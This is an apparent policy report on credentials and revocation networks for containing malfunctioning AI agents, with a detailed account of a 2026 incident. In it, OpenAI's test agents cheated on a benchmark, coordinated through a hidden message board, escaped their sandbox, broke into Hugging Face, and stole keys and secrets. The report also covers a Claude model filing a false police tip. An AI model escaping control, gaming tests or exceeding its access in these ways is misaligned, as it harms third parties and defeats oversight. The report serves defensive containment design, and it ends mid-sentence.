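# Agent identity infrastructure for rapid containment of fast-moving AI incidents

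## What an agent credential is and what it means to contain an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and online services with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents combine a language model with a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act. The model plans a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. A single task may take an agent through the websites of many unrelated companies. Agent identity infrastructure is the set of credentials, registers and shared protocols that would let those companies recognise the agent. Its advocates hope that when an agent malfunctions, somebody could also withdraw its credential, and every company that checks credentials would stop serving it within minutes.

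*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need with a hypothetical case, an idea it credits to Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. A user runs an agent that recommends things to watch and buy, and it queries search engines, shops and discussion forums all day. Then it begins to malfunction, perhaps by chance or through a prompt injection (text an attacker has planted for the model to read as an instruction). Without the user noticing, it spams the forums, overloads services with malformed requests and sends prompt injections to other agents.

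A forum receiving the agent's requests has two obvious remedies. It can cancel the agent's access token, the string of characters that the forum accepts as proof of permission, or it can block the internet address that the requests come from. Neither remedy stops the agent from using an online shop where it also has access, or from trying services it has never used before. The forum and the shop cannot easily discover that they have the same problem, because each knows the agent by a different token. Internet addresses are not a reliable way to identify the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that they change and that unrelated people share them. The forum could write to the user, but a user with many agents running in the background may not read the message.

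According to the 2024 paper, it is unclear how much disruption one such agent would cause, and the company running the agent might ignore complaints. The gap extends beyond this example. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, finds that when agents of different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. On the open internet, no central authority governs these interactions.

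### What an agent ID contains

To remedy this, Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each instance have its own ID. An instance is one running agent with its own history, distinct from the underlying model or product. Two customers of the same assistant have separate instances, and one can go wrong while the other behaves well.

An ID consists of an identifier and some attributes. The identifier has the form system:instance. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, and the part after it is unique to each instance, so a block can apply to a single agent or to every agent built on the same system. Attributes are any other information that might help those who deal with the agent. The paper suggests starting with a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the agent's "ancestors"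 (the agents that created it) and "descendants" (the agents it has created).

Those links between an agent and its sub-agents matter when the agent splits up its work. In another of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to place them. Each sub-agent's ID links back to the original agent, so an investigator can trace any one call to the agent behind all of them. An access token doesn't allow this because it belongs to one service and doesn't record which agent created which.

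Identity is harder to define for software than for aircraft, so the proposal needs rules for cases that never arise with tail numbers. When a user reloads a saved session, the instance keeps its ID. When a user regenerates an answer and continues from there, the new branch gets its own ID with a link to the old one. Fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) can change the model's behaviour, so the fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier. A determined user can still avoid these links by copying the old conversation by hand into a new instance.

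With IDs in place, the recommendation agent presents the same ID everywhere. The forum blocks that ID and uses the information in it to alert the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent for its user. The deployer receives complaints about the same ID from several unconnected companies, investigates, and can shut the agent down.

### Why a stranger should believe it

Three parties besides the deployer have a role. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The issuer creates and digitally signs the credential, a statement of what the agent is or what it may do. The issuer can later declare the credential invalid. The relying service is the website, interface or platform that checks the credential before serving the agent. One company can be both deployer and issuer.

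A relying service has usually never met the agent before. Chan and colleagues name four conditions that must hold before it can trust an ID, and they match the first three with attacks:

1. The ID that arrives is the ID that the issuer made. An attacker who alters it on the way is *tampering*.
2. The issuer named on the ID really made it. An attacker who invents an ID and puts someone else's name on it commits *ID spoofing*.
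3. The ID belongs to the agent presenting it. An attacker who attaches a genuine ID to a different agent commits *instance spoofing*.
4. The service trusts the issuer.

Existing technology largely addresses the first two. The encrypted connections that browsers already use protect an ID in transit, and digital signatures defend against a forged issuer. The issuer keeps one number secret, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the text of the credential. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or some other claim.

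Instance spoofing is harder to stop. An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, so a thief needs only a copy. A better design gives the agent its own private key and requires a new signature with each request, so a stolen credential is useless without the key. But someone may copy the whole agent, including the key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that software agents can multiply indefinitely with no cryptographic difference between the copies, and that only tying an instance to particular hardware could make it unique.

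Suppose the recommendation agent delegates price comparison to a sub-agent. The crude method is to lend it the user's own login, but then no shop can tell user, agent and sub-agent apart. A newer method, "on-behalf-of" delegation, issues a token that names the user and the acting agent separately. Each further step should narrow the permissions. This method works for a single step, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for chains, where A delegates to B and B to C, that lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a human principal.

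Cryptography cannot guarantee the fourth condition, and the 2024 paper sets it aside. A valid signature shows who vouched for an agent, but not whether the vouching is reliable. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Even an honest and careful issuer cannot promise much about an agent's conduct, because an agent with valid and accurate credentials can read a prompt injection a second after the check and act outside its mandate. This is the main reason for wanting revocable credentials.

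### Four different acts

People who discuss stopping an agent often run together four things that have different effects.

*Revocation* means that the issuer declares a credential invalid before it expires. Relying services that learn of the revocation then turn the agent away, but the agent itself keeps running. It may have jobs queued or hold access tokens that a service issued before the revocation, and it can still act wherever no credential is required.

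*Quarantine* is a reversible restriction that stops or limits an agent while preserving its record and state. The deployer might pause the recommendation agent, or a forum might let it read but not post. Because its memory and logs are preserved, an investigator can look for the prompt injection, and the agent can resume where it left off if the alarm was false. An issuer can impose a form of quarantine by suspending the agent's credential, which it can later restore. The agent keeps running after a suspension, so someone else has to preserve its state.

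*Permanent removal* ends an identity. The issuer retires the identifier and never issues another credential under it, and the principal loses whatever standing the agent had built up. Removal makes sense after an investigation but seldom during an emergency, when nobody yet knows what went wrong. It does not require deleting the agent's records, and deleting them would destroy evidence.

*Attribution* means establishing which agent acted and, if needed, which principal it acts for. Attribution alone does not stop an agent. Containment usually requires only identifying the agent, since a forum can refuse an agent by its identifier without knowing whose it is. Unmasking is the further step of linking a pseudonymous credential to the principal's legal identity. The 2025 paper treats the link between an agent and a legal person as separate infrastructure from the agent ID, and stresses that this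 link need not make the person's identity public.

Someone who confuses revocation with shutdown will declare an incident over while the agent is still working through its queue. If they confuse it with attribution, they will think that every emergency stop requires identifying who is responsible, and will either give up privacy unnecessarily or waste time on the search. The natural measure of success for revocation is the exposure window, the time between the first harmful act and the moment the last service stops accepting the agent.

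### The case for containment by credential

In the malfunctioning-agent scenario, each service still blocks the agent separately, and the deployer handles the rest of the containment. Containment by credential is supposed to let the issuer shut the agent out everywhere with one act, even at services that have not detected a problem. The case for building such a system rests on roughly these premises.

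1. Some agents will do serious harm across many services, and will do it faster than those services can coordinate by hand.
2. Somebody can detect the harm and connect it to a credential while most of the damage is still to come.
3. News of a revocation reaches the relying services, and they act on it, quickly enough to shorten the exposure window by a useful amount.
4. Where the fault lies in a shared model version, scaffold or supplier, credentials identify the affected agents without sweeping in too many others.
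5. Enough of the services through which agents can do damage insist on a credential, and an agent that loses one cannot easily get another or manage without.
6. All this can happen without exposing the people behind the agents, except under conditions that justify it.
7. Someone has legitimate authority to order a revocation across platforms, and mistaken or abusive orders are rare enough, and easy enough to undo, that the system prevents more harm than it causes.

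If all seven premises hold, giving agents revocable credentials is worthwhile. If the fifth is only partly true, the system will contain some agents and miss others, but it may still be worth having. A failure of the second is more damaging, because a fast revocation network is of little use to people who don't know what to revoke. Even if the first five hold, the system could still be a bad idea if the sixth or seventh fails.

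The original proposal does not go this far. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, chiefly where agents move money or contact people, and they wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs, at a reduced rate if necessary. Under that policy, if an issuer revoked an agent's credential, the agent could continue without one, but more slowly. That might be enough against a spammer, whose harm depends on volume, but it would do little against an agent that needs only one request to empty an account. Containment in the strong sense requires services to refuse uncredentialed agents, at least for dangerous actions. Such a rule would burden everyone who runs an agent without a deployer to arrange an ID.

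### Where adoption stands in 2026

Agent identity has wide support as a principle. In May 2026 Singapore convened an international meeting on AI safety research. The resulting consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The second, traceable identity, calls for each agentic system to have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in scope and lifetime and that the agent cannot pass on. These should let others check whom they are dealing with, allow attribution afterwards, and support intervention when a system malfunctions. A separate principle, interruptibility, covers switches that halt the agent itself, but neither principle is binding.

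Actual practice is less consistent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so a website can verify that a request comes from that product, but not which user's instance sent it. Many organisations do less than this internally. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues collected, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Cancelling a shared key to stop one agent also cuts off everything else that uses the key.

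The largest missing piece is a credential issuer that most services would trust. Web browsers come with a list of certificate authorities whose signatures they accept, so they can check a website they have never visited. Agents have no equivalent. Otsuka and colleagues report that the products on sale use incompatible credential formats and different roots of trust, and that a service contacted by another organisation's agent typically has no prior reason to trust the credential's issuer. The "agent cards" in Google's Agent2Agent protocol are self-declared, so an operator can write anything on them.

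There are many candidates for the job. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) promotes one open framework. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports on trust layers from several other organizations, including GLEIF, which oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in September that the question of who is on the other end of an agent's transaction, and how to confirm it, is still unresolved. At NIST, the US standards agency, Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) set out principles for designing one in late October, in *Design Tenets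 for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identity frameworks would be effective or practical at scale. A year later, that still seems right. Until services agree on whose credentials to accept, revoking a credential can take effect only at services that recognise its issuer.

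## How quickly agent incidents spread, and how quickly their sources are found

Five things have to happen before an agent's exposure window closes, often in different organisations:

1. *Detection*: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. *Attribution*: somebody works out which agent is responsible, or which agent population (all the instances that share some attribute, such as a model version or a supplier).
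3. *Decision*: a person or a rule with the authority to do so orders a stop.
4. *Propagation*: the order reaches the services that the agent uses.
5. *Enforcement*: those services turn the agent away and close any sessions it already has open.

A revocation network speeds up propagation and part of enforcement. Credentials may also help with attribution, because a service that notices trouble has an identifier to report. Neither helps much with detection or decision, so the scheme's value depends on how much of the response time each stage takes. The stages can also happen out of order. In the best-documented incident of 2026, the victim blocked the agents a week before anybody knew where they came from.

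### A simple model of harm

Suppose that *N* agents each take *r* actions a minute, and that *T* minutes pass before they are all shut out. The number of actions they take is

*N* × *r* × *T*.

A hypothetical group of 1,200 agents, each taking 2 actions a minute, would take 24,000 actions in 10 minutes, 1,152,000 in 8 hours, and about 34.6 million in 10 days.

*T* is the sum of the five stages, so a minute saved in any of them prevents the same 2,400 actions, but the same saving prevents a larger share of the harm when the other stages are short. If detection, attribution and decision together take 8 hours, and warning every service by hand takes another hour, a revocation network that cuts that last hour to 5 minutes prevents 132,000 of 1,296,000 actions, about a tenth. If the earlier stages take only 10 minutes, the same network prevents 132,000 of 168,000, nearly four fifths.

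A delay allows more actions when the agent population is growing. If 1,200 agents double every hour, there are 256 times as many after 8 hours, or 307,200. With smooth doubling, they take about 53 million actions in those 8 hours, half of them in the last hour, compared with 1.15 million for the steady population. In the first 10 minutes, growth increases the number of actions by only about 6%.

The model treats all actions as equally harmful, but a single bank transfer can do far more harm than a thousand forum posts. In the model, *N* is also the number of misbehaving agents, which can rise without anyone launching a new one, as happened in July 2026.

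### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That month, agents OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another notes in a software repository they all used. They then used flaws in the repository to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to the tasks and clues to how the scoring worked.

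Information about the timing comes mainly from the companies involved and one outside inquiry. Hugging Face, the victim, described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and published a detailed timeline on 27 July. That timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out that investigation with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

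| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since Hugging Face's first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the test environment | 3 days 4½ hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data to an agent | 0 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11½ hours |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters of machines | 18 hours |
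| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access | 2 days 9½ hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems | 8 days 7½ hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | about 9 days |

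For Hugging Face, the incident began on 11 July, but OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for much longer. They had been leaving messages in the repository since May, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July attack. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

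METR counted 53 agents posting on the main message board three hours after the first message, and 76 after six hours. The total eventually reached about 1,200, partly because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. This growth was fast, but far slower than doubling every hour. Participation in the attack grew faster than the number of agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Within hours, over 90% were, and about 700 agents joined in all. These counts are approximate because METR reconstructed many of the timings and had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

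The spread also did not centre on any one agent for long. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Revoking the first agent's credential after ten hours would probably have achieved little.

**When it was noticed.** OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the repository both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. They had therefore finished detection and much of attribution two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.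 The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the repository offline, and led to the rebuild. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the message board was.

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Its announcement, on a Thursday, says that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday the 11th. Detection took up most of the attack's duration if the Monday date is right, but less than a day if it happened on Saturday, with the response taking the rest. Either way, several layers of security software produced signals during the attack,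 but nobody raised their priority or put them together, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

**When the source was identified.** Hugging Face used AI to analyse its logs in hours rather than the usual days, although it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines after the commercial models it tried first refused to handle real attack code. Even so, it said in its 16 July announcement that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, and neither company linked OpenAI to the attack. OpenAI's responders did not find the link until 20 July, when they were following up the company's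 alert from the day before and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

Press accounts broadly agree with this. Paganini's *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), a Security Affairs article summarising a Reuters report, dates the companies' first conversation about the breach to around 20 July, after the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

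At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks that some outside process probably killed them. The attack was therefore already fading on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and had the cloud company Modal cut off a hacked customer machine that the agents were using as a base.

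The lockout did work on the remaining agents. One told the others that a stolen Hugging Face token was now invalid. Another took an error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. A third found that a token for a different service had expired and considered making a new one.

None of this stopped the agents inside OpenAI, where tests continued for another six days. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a password store, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account for themselves, which responders deleted eight hours later. Finding every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads of that model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version running on 29 July. These delays occurred even though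 OpenAI had full authority over its own machines and did not need to persuade anyone else to act.

The model's invented rate of 2 actions a minute per agent is far higher than the rate recorded in July. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or fewer than 3 a minute for all the agents combined. On 11 July, the busiest day, 700 agents took 7,677 actions, which is about one per agent every two hours and more than 200 times lower than the assumed rate. The agents did much more that these logs do not cover, but the attack on Hugging Face evidently did not involve a high volume of actions. A small number of important steps did the damage, so a count of actions is a poor guide to that kind of harm.

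The intervals between those steps suggest that same-day containment would have prevented most of the damage, and that containment within minutes was not necessary. If Hugging Face had shut the agents out within 11 hours of the first leak, they would not have run commands on its servers. Shutting them out within 18 hours would still have stopped them from gaining administrator access across its clusters. The next incident may require faster containment, because much of the delay on 11 July came from the agents developing methods that are now known.

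### Whether a credential would have helped Hugging Face

This analysis is all inference, since none of the agents carried a credential of the kind that Chan and colleagues propose. The gap was largest in attribution. If the agents' requests had carried a signed ID naming OpenAI as the issuer, with an address for complaints, Hugging Face could have reported the ID by 13 July. OpenAI would then have learned of the problem six days before its own alert, and could have stopped the tests before the agents broke further into its systems.

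It probably would not have gone so smoothly. OpenAI did not intend these agents to have open internet access, so it would have had little reason to give them credentials for use there. Much of their traffic came through the hacked machine at Modal, and they logged in with credentials stolen from real users. An agent trying to get around a restriction also has no reason to attach its ID to the attempt.

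Hugging Face already had some evidence of where the agents came from. METR found that Hugging Face had rejected some of their requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report adds that Hugging Face found the hostname of OpenAI's repository during its own investigation. Evidently, these clues did not lead to a prompt call to OpenAI. A signed ID would be harder to dismiss than a hostname, which might only show that someone had hacked OpenAI. But someone at Hugging Face would still have had to look for the ID, and someone at OpenAI would have had to answer. A staffed emergency contact at each company might have saved nearly as much time as signed IDs.

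The expected gain at the other stages is small. Hugging Face failed to combine signals it already had, and adding another field to its logs would not have fixed that. OpenAI's mistaken decision of 27 June concerned agents on its own network that it knew were its own, so the remedy there is better procedure. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30. It is also building tools to halt tests across the company. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to approve containment steps before they need them.

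Credentials could also have made the intrusion harder. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. If each token had required a signature from its owner's private key, the copies would have been useless. That would have closed the route the agents took, though they might well have found another.

The incident also shows that any system of this kind is at risk if its signing keys are stolen. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents stole a key that the company used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens themselves. They did the same to the repository at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents from a different test found signing material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Cancelling forged tokens one at a time does not help while the forger still has the key. The issuer would have to replace the key and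 reissue every legitimate credential that depended on it.

### Incidents too small to notice

Most unsanctioned actions by agents are much smaller, and the difficulty with these is that nobody notices them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of its 122 test runs. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

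These counts measure how common the behaviour was, not how long it took to discover each act. They do show that the testers could trace each action to a particular run, which is easy for someone who has the agents' transcripts. A website that receives one odd request has to trace it back to an agent it knows nothing about. A credential would give the website something to report and the institute a way to find the run. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the website notices the request. With two actions per run, perhaps at different sites, there may be no visible pattern. A credential would speed up attribution here, but detection would still depend on the people running the tests.

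In July 2026, a Claude model made by the AI company Anthropic submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic described a wider set of such actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

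The harm model barely applies to this case. One agent took one action, which was over before anyone could have revoked its credential. The two months delayed the correction. If the spam filter had not caught the tip, detectives might have spent that time on a false lead.

Of the three incidents, a visible credential would most plausibly have made a large difference in this one, though that is again an inference. If the form had recorded that the tip came from an AI agent, with an identifier that Anthropic could look up, the police could have discounted the tip on arrival and asked Anthropic about it the same day. Detection and attribution together might have taken hours instead of two months. But the agent would have had to present the credential, and the police would have had to check for it. A site for murder tips could ask agents to declare themselves, but it could not safely require a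 credential from everyone, because it needs to accept information from frightened people who will not identify themselves.

### Attackers who use agents deliberately

In all three incidents, the agents belonged to organisations that wanted to stop them once they knew what was happening, but criminals and hostile states will want their agents to keep going. CISA found in November 2026 that agentic attack tools raise the speed and scale of attacks. In the harm model, the effects of speed (*r*) and scale (*N*) multiply. If an attacker has twice as many agents and each works twice as fast, they do as much harm in 15 minutes as they would otherwise have done in an hour, so defenders have a quarter of the time to respond. In its report, OpenAI also expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents and to use them more skilfully than its own stray agents did.

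Such attackers will steal credentials, forge them, or target systems that require none. OpenAI's agents did all three in July without any attacker directing them. They used real users' leaked tokens, forged others with stolen keys, and took over a machine at Modal that was running an application with no login requirement.

Revocation still helps when an attacker steals a genuine credential and its owner learns of the theft. In August 2025, for example, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the access tokens of the compromised Drift application. Otherwise, agent identity helps against attackers indirectly. If honest agents identify themselves, a service can restrict unidentified agents and reserve its riskiest functions for agents that someone is accountable for.

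## How a revocation reaches every service

Suppose that an issuer revokes the recommendation agent's credential at noon. At that moment, only a record in the issuer's own database has changed. The forum and the shop go on admitting the agent until word reaches them, and it then has further to travel inside each company. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the journey into six stages:

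1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system puts a signed message in a queue.
3. The recipient's system acknowledges the message.
4. The recipient checks the signature and stores the message.
5. Every gateway (a program that admits or refuses requests) starts to refuse the agent, and confirms that it has done so.
6. None of the agent's later requests has any effect.

All six fall within propagation and enforcement, the parts of the exposure window that a revocation network can shorten.

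Most of the delay usually comes from services that avoid asking the issuer about an agent at every request, because doing so is slow. A service may instead store and reuse (cache) an earlier answer. It may also accept self-contained tokens, which carry their own signature and expiry time, so that it can verify them without contacting the issuer. In the draft internet standard *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) warns that an issuer may be unable to revoke such tokens without extra mechanisms.

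If no service rechecks a 60-minute token, it keeps working for up to 60 minutes after revocation, or 30 minutes on average if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life. At the earlier hypothetical rate of 2 actions a minute, an agent could take 60 more actions in those 30 minutes, and a group of 1,200 agents could take 72,000. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, may take up to an hour to respond when someone deletes a user's account, because it waits for the existing token to expire.

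The table compares the main ways of shortening this delay. Apart from the two Microsoft figures, the settings are illustrative.

| Method | Setting | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recheck | 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Revocation list | Issuer updates it hourly, service downloads it hourly | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Live query or introspection | Service reuses each answer for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2½ minutes |
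| Short-lived credential | 5-minute lifetime | 5 minutes | 2½ minutes |
| Pushed signal that arrives | Microsoft's stated limit | 15 minutes | – |
| Pushed signal that never arrives | Microsoft's longest token, 28 hours | 28 hours | 14 hours |

### Lists and live queries

The issuer signs a revocation list, which contains every unexpired credential it has revoked, and posts it at a public address. Services download the list at intervals and check each agent against their own copy. A revocation may have to wait for the issuer's next update and then for the service's next download, so if both happen hourly, it can take up to two hours to reach a service.

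The issuer learns that a service fetched the list, but not which agents visit that service. Other people can read the list too, though some designs protect anonymity. The main drawback is that every service downloads information about agents that will never visit it. The list can be compact, however, since at one bit per credential, the status of a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes.

In a live status query, the service checks a single credential with the issuer when an agent presents it. OAuth, the standard that many online services use for access tokens, supports this through token introspection. It works well with reference tokens, which only point to a record that the issuer keeps. The service sends the token to the issuer, which looks up the record and replies with what the agent may do. To revoke the token, the issuer deletes the record, so the next lookup fails.

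Without caching, a revocation takes effect almost immediately, but every request has to wait for the issuer's reply. The issuer also learns which services each agent uses and when, so an issuer with many customers would accumulate a detailed log of their agents' activity.

Caching reduces both the load and the detail in the log. If 1,200 agents each make 2 requests a minute to one service, the service sends 2,400 queries a minute. If it reuses each answer for five minutes, it sends only 240 a minute, but a revoked agent may keep its access for up to five more minutes. Alternatively, the agent can fetch a signed, dated confirmation that it hasn't been revoked and attach it to its requests, as websites have done with their certificates. The issuer then doesn't see which services the agent uses. The delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how old a confirmation the services will accept.

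### Credentials that expire quickly

If credentials expire within minutes, an issuer can revoke an agent's access by declining to renew them, without announcing the revocation to every service. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests lifetimes of about five minutes. Services only need to check a credential's signature and expiry time. The issuer can tell that an agent is still active, but if one credential works everywhere, it can't tell which services the agent is using.

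Shorter credential lifetimes burden the issuer and honest agents. An agent that runs all day needs 288 five-minute credentials instead of 24 hourly ones. Each renewal adds a short wait, and the issuer has to be available at all times. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risks.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that a task may outlast the agent's first access token, so the agent needs a secure way to obtain new ones. In OAuth this is often a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for fresh access tokens. The issuer must also cancel the refresh token, or the agent can keep replacing its access tokens as they expire.

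### Pushed signals

Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, each service first sets up a message stream with the issuer. When the issuer revokes something, it notifies the services with a signed message. *Shared Signals Framework* (Tulshibagwale, 2023), an early draft, set out two forms of delivery: the issuer can push the message to the service, or the service can poll the issuer for new messages at intervals.

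The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what the messages contain. A "session revoked" message identifies the sender, the intended recipient, and the session or user concerned. It may also give the reason for the revocation and the time it occurred. The format allows a delay between the revocation and the creation of the message. In an illustrative example in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), that delay is 168 seconds.

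Both specifications became final in September 2025. Before that, according to the OpenID Foundation (2025), services that relied on another company's login had no way to receive security updates after the user logged in, even though sessions often last for days or weeks. Getting different companies' products to work together is taking longer. The working group wrote an interoperability profile for CAEP, but decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

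Pushing revocations to services creates its own privacy problem. The issuer must either know which services each agent uses, which reveals the agent's activities to the issuer, or send every revocation to every service. In the second case, services receive information about agents that have never used them, and the message may identify a user by email address.

Microsoft has the most operating experience with this method. It previewed its version in October 2020 and released the full product in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). When an administrator revokes a user's tokens, Microsoft's login system sends an event to services such as Exchange, its email server. The next time the user's app presents its token, Exchange refuses it, even if it has not expired, and sends the app back to the login system. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response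 but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership can take up to a day.

The method now also covers some software identities, which resemble agents more closely than office workers do. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled or high-risk application can lose access to Microsoft's main data interface within a few minutes, rather than the usual 60 to 90 minutes, but only some applications and licences qualify.

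Because Microsoft relies on the signals, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours, so a service that misses a signal can keep accepting a revoked token for up to that long. If signals take 5 minutes to arrive but more than about 3% of services never receive them, the average delay is longer than with one-hour tokens and no signals. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good.

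Microsoft's scheme also excludes guest accounts, which organisations give to outsiders. An agent using other companies' services is in a similar position to a guest. Microsoft both issues the tokens and runs most of the services that check them, so its 15-minute figure is weak evidence of how fast signals would travel between unrelated companies.

A service or security firm may notice trouble before the issuer does. Parecki's Global Token Revocation draft gives it a way to ask the issuer for a revocation. The issuer must cancel all refresh tokens of the user named in the request, should cancel the access tokens where it can, and must make the user log in again before issuing new tokens. Because the request names a user rather than an agent, ten agents working under one account could all lose access. The draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF, the body that sets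 internet standards.

### When the issuer cannot be reached

When a service cannot get an up-to-date revocation list or an answer to its query, it can either fail open (admit the agent anyway) or fail closed (refuse it).

If services fail open, an attacker who can cut their connection to the issuer can also stop a revocation from taking effect. If they fail closed, an outage at the issuer stops every agent it has credentialed, so an attacker could easily disable many agents by flooding the issuer's servers with traffic. Even without an attack, an issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

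Short-lived credentials fail closed, because they soon expire if an agent cannot renew them. A downloaded revocation list gradually fails open as it goes out of date. Pushed signals are riskier, because a service cannot distinguish a broken stream from a period with no revocations unless it receives regular test messages.

Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents longer-lived tokens as a way to withstand outages. These tokens help office workers, who can keep working while the login system is down, but they make containment harder because a malfunctioning agent can keep working too.

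A service can
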